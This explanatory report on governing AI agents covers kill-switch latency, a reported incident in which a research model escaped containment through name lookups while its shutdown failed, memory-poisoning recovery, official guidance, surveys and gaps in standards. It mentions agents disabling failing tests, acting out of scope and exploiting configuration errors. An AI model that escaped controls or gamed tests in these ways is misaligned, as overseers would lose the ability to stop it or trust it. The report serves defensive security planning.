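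False alarms do more harm when they stop runs automatically. In the example with 50,000 runs, the detector would interrupt about 500 honest runs. A stranger could also keep the bug-fixing agent out of service by filing reports designed to trigger a stop. The company could first suspend only the run that crossed the threshold, and stop the whole agent if several runs cross it or if a credential is at risk.

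Some alerts need a person's judgment, but a company can limit how long that person has to decide. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An agent making one tool call every ten seconds could still make 180 calls before that deadline.

### OpenAI's halt system

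A shutdown mechanism can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet through name lookups. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work. Forkast reports that the model ran for another two and a half hours, enough for 900 more calls at the same rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure.

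In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system for tracking and stopping its research models. OpenAI says the system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself, because a stop command that depends on a broken system may never arrive.

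The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to intervene. The full delay is

T = t(detect) + t(decide) + t(halt)

If detection takes 15 minutes, the decision to stop the agent takes 30 minutes and the halt itself takes 35 seconds, the total is about 46 minutes. Reducing the halt to one second would barely change that. Most companies would gain more from faster detection and from deciding in advance which alerts should stop a run automatically.

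A smaller company doesn't need a system on that scale, but it should test its own controls. Staff can start a harmless run, trigger the breaker and check that the agent makes no further calls, its tokens no longer work and its programs have stopped. They should repeat the test with the usual control server switched off.

### Restoring memory and code

Recovery requires clean copies that the agent could not have changed. The AWS and SANS guide recommends backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage that the agent has no credentials to access. The last clean copy may be much older than the first alert.

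Suppose the bug-fixing agent saved a false note on 3 March and a maintainer noticed it on 20 March. The log shows that 14 later runs retrieved the note and that two of them changed code. The company could recover in this order:

1. Keep the frozen state for the investigation, and restore memory from a copy made on 2 March.
2. Add back later notes only if their recorded sources are trustworthy and none of them descends from the false note.
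3. Review all 14 runs, undo the two code changes and rebuild the program from reviewed code on a new machine.
4. Replace every credential that those runs could have exposed.
5. Repeat the original attack as a test, then restart the agent with limited access.

Without a record of memory reads and writes, the company would have to discard every note and review every run since 2 March. If one of the 14 runs posted private information publicly, the company would still have to tell the people whose information was exposed.

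## Where current practice falls short

A company can follow such a recovery plan only if it knows which agents it runs, which accounts they use and who is in charge of them. Government agencies recommend tracking this, but surveys and an audit from 2026 suggest that many organisations don't.

### Guidance from six agencies

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks into five groups:

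| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example for the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone else uses its identity | One token opens all 40 repositories |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at the start, or separates its parts poorly | Tests run where the tokens are stored |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | The agent disables a failing test |
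| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A second agent trusts a false summary |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why something happened or who is responsible | Comments appear under a maintainer's name |

The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access. Organisations should start small and extend an agent's access gradually. They should also consider whether they need an agent, because simplifying or dropping a repetitive task may be safer than automating it.

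The advice is this cautious partly because the agencies doubt that anyone can yet verify an agent's security. They say that the available security tools have gaps, the relevant standards are immature and small changes in wording can alter test results, and that these limits make reliable validation "nearly impossible". It makes sense to limit the damage a failure could do if nobody can measure how likely a failure is.

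Many organisations already let agents work with infrastructure or act without human approval. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. Agents worked with cloud infrastructure at 44% of their organisations and with development pipelines at 35%. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

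TechIntelPro's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents*, however, reports a third survey in which 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier actions. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Human review is a reasonable compromise, but the agencies are not entirely consistent about it. Their advice, read strictly, would keep agents away from riskier tasks altogether, yet they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions.

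The bug-fixing agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. Sorting public reports is low-risk, but private issues are sensitive and the agent's fixes end up on customers' computers. To come close to following the agencies' advice, the company would have to remove the agent's access to private issues and let it only propose changes for a maintainer to merge.

### What surveys and an audit found

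Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem being measured. Aembit, which sells access control for agents, paid for Baron's survey and helped write the questions. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, did the same for the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*. Zenity, also a security vendor, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). *Global CISO Insights 2026* comes from Okta, which sells identity products, and Illumio, which sells network segmentation, supplied the commentary on the survey that Zorz describes.

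ISACA is a professional association, so it has a less direct commercial interest in its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), but the poll asked about AI systems in general.

| Practice | Finding | Source, sample and interest |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 82% have unknown agents in their systems | Cloud Security Alliance; 418 responses; Token Security paid |
| Inventory | Fewer than half of security chiefs can confidently say where their agents are, what they can access or what they may do | Okta; more than 300 executives; sells identity products |
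| Named owners | Only 15% say that at least 76% of their agents have a defined owner | Cloud Security Alliance; apparently the Zenity survey |
| Shared accounts | 43% use shared service accounts, 31% let agents act as a human user and 36% give agents their own identity (some do more than one) | Baron; 228 responses; Aembit paid |
| Access reviews | 33% don't know how often agents' credentials change, and 9% say rarely or never | Baron; as above |
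| Logging | 84% claim visibility into how AI reaches data and systems, but only 49% can see and audit every action | Zorz; 1,100 responses; commentary by Illumio |
| Shutdown | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and 32% believe they could do it within an hour | ISACA; more than 3,400 responses; professional association |

Two rows measure the practice in question only indirectly. Changing a credential doesn't involve reviewing what it gives access to, and the shutdown figures reflect people's beliefs rather than test results. In Baron's survey, 64% were moderately or very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. That looks better than ISACA's result, but a company can't know whether its confidence is justified until it has timed a drill.

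The wording of a question or a headline can also make a problem look worse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reported that 68% could not clearly tell agents' actions from humans'. In the survey, 32% said they could tell "very clearly", so the 68% presumably includes people who can usually tell. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them. Some answers are also hard to reconcile: 18% said they used no agents, but only 15% said they used none in production.

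Counts of incidents have similar problems. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, but acting out of scope could mean anything from running an unnecessary search to deleting a database. In the more specific survey that Zorz describes, three in four organisations had seen an AI-related security issue or a warning sign of one, and about a quarter said an agent had reached data it should not have seen.

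Audits are stronger evidence than opinion surveys because auditors check records. According to ExecutiveGov, the US Department of Agriculture inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorisation to operate and were missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system. Two of the nine authorised systems lacked required security documents, so seven of the 82 (9%) had both authorisation and the documents. The inspector general had no product to sell, but the inspection covered all kinds of AI at a single department, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is among agents elsewhere.

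Companies reuse existing accounts for agents partly because it is much quicker than setting up new authentication. About 40% of Baron's respondents who could give an estimate said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took four days or more. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely get around to it.

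Many organisations also rely on the wrong kind of control. Most of the 1,100 decision-makers agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, the least common answer. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most common, which matches what NVIDIA's red team found in practice.

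Security teams don't know about some of their companies' agents. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside sales and project-tracking software often run on an employee's credentials and get past device and identity controls. The finding comes from another vendor, Nudge Security, but it suggests that companies should search for agents in their business software as well as on their developers' laptops.

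### The state of the standards

None of the main standards efforts for agents is binding on companies, and the one that should be most useful to them, NIST's control overlays, is far from finished. The overlays adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance, so a company would not have to work out for itself which controls apply to an agent.

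NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. (A September executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) On 20 October, 14 months after the concept paper, both agent overlays were still proposals. NIST had released an outline only for the predictive AI overlay.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, sets no requirements of its own. NIST will support open protocols, research agent identity and security testing, and write voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence purchasing requirements and financial supervision, so companies may eventually have to follow them. The identity work is also at an early stage. The NCCoE released a concept paper in February, and by late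 October the work had reached general principles, set out in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it as a resource. A company can use it to check whether it has overlooked a major risk, but the list is voluntary, and reading it does not show that a company's agents are secure.

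*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the most concrete official advice on testing and shutdown. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The agencies recommend strict allowlists, ways to stop an agent quickly, regular drills, and having people and AI attack the controls before anyone relies on them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the US government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes.

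The document also partly addresses Anthropic's complaint that NIST's definition of an incident leaves out harm an agent does with access it was given. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks an explicit or implicit limit. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them. A company therefore needs procedures for both control incidents and prompt injection.

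On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. Some practitioners have not waited for these documents. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) describes a toolkit that more than 30 security chiefs developed in weekly meetings.

### How a control can belong to nobody

An agent depends on several organisations, each of which controls only part of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes the division of work in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*:

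- Model developers defend against prompt injection and memory poisoning, and help others to add safeguards.
- Deployers run the sandbox, limit access, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs.
- Outside services that agents deal with, such as online shops, may be able to check what an agent has authority to do.
- Users decide which tasks to give an agent and how much access to grant.

The Forum also lists suppliers of tools and harnesses but gives them no specific duties, a serious omission because the harness often determines whether anything checks a tool call. The Forum doesn't treat a company that builds an agent on someone else's model as a separate party either. Its members develop models, so they benefit when others take responsibility for the rest of the system, although deployers do set most permissions.

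The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a company's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its access, and the agent keeps using permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check, and can also reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

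The agencies treat this as a design failure, but it could easily come from a division of work in which everyone expects someone else to check each request:

| Party | What it does | Why it does not check each request |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model to resist injections | It cannot see the company's permissions |
| Agent builder | Offers a check on each request as an optional setting | It leaves the choice to the deployer |
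| Tool supplier | Provides the scheduling component | It expects the agent's software to refuse improper requests |
| Deployer | Approves the component at installation | It believes the agent's software checks every request |
| User | Gives the agent support tickets | Support staff cannot see or change the settings |

The deployer can find such a gap by withdrawing a permission while the agent is running and checking whether the next request fails. It should also keep a list that names one person to maintain and test each control. In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents would hold security or IT responsible for an agent's unintended action, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% were unsure.

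Nandakumara suggests that the business leader who approved the agent should answer for the outcome, and that the security chief should answer for the agent's access limits and how quickly staff can stop it. He argues that an organisation cannot pass this responsibility to a vendor. But an organisation can only configure the controls its suppliers provide, so it should ask about them before it buys.

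### Few tests of a complete deployment

Researchers mostly test controls one at a time, which can't show how often an attack would get past all of them. That depends on whether the controls miss the same attacks. Suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks, a human approver misses 10% and a sandbox fails to contain 5%. An attack gets past all three 0.1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 5% of the time if every attack that escapes the sandbox also gets past the other two.

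A convincing test would cover a complete deployment, let the attackers adapt and report how often they succeeded. The closest published work does only part of this:

| Test | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GitInject | Runs in real pipelines and tests safeguards both separately and together | Used the same nine attacks against every safeguard |
| Gray Swan's competition | Hundreds of people adapted their attacks | Tested models in prepared scenarios, not a company's full set of controls |
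| NVIDIA's red team | Experienced attackers targeted working agents | Gives no success rates |
| OpenAI's attacks on its training environment | Strong models attacked a whole environment and found escapes | OpenAI tested its own system, which is very different from an ordinary company's |

The Frontier Model Forum reports that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark or method for simulating attacks. It also wants tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them, and research into whether tired users still provide useful oversight.

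A company can run a smaller version of the missing test. It could copy the bug-fixing agent's whole deployment, replace the real secrets with dummy ones and give outside testers a few weeks to attack it. It would record the number of successful attacks, the number of completed bug fixes and how long it took someone to notice each attack. Repeating the test with one control switched off at a time would show which controls make a difference. The results would apply only to that version of the agent, and a few weeks might be too short to show what a patient attacker could do.

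### Ordinary security or new controls

Practitioners disagree about how much of this problem is new. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should secure them within their existing frameworks. The AWS and SANS guide, as Help Net Security describes it, also relies on the access system a company already runs. The Frontier Model Forum, however, argues that existing frameworks were not designed for agents. For example, login standards such as OAuth were built for applications that behave predictably and act for a single person or machine.

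Several of the worst public cases support the first view. The thief in the Salesloft Drift case used stolen tokens, and the attacker who altered Amazon Q used a token with too much access. Thousands of MCP servers offer their tools without authentication. Companies knew how to prevent such failures long before they had agents. The audit at the Department of Agriculture found that even basic record-keeping was missing.

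The case for new controls rests mainly on attacks that use only legitimate access. Correct logins and patched servers would not have prevented the leak from issue 815 or the false note in the agent's memory. Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police involved no attacker.

The two sides partly agree. The Forum accepts that established standards still apply to infrastructure, and the six agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Capable agents also make ordinary mistakes more harmful. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

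A company with limited time should start with the ordinary measures, because they are well understood and would have prevented or limited much of the known damage. For the bug-fixing agent, that means a token with narrow permissions, a closed network and a named owner before more elaborate measures such as trust labels for memory. If the agent still reads both strangers' reports and private issues, the company also needs a rule that stops it from publishing what it has read.
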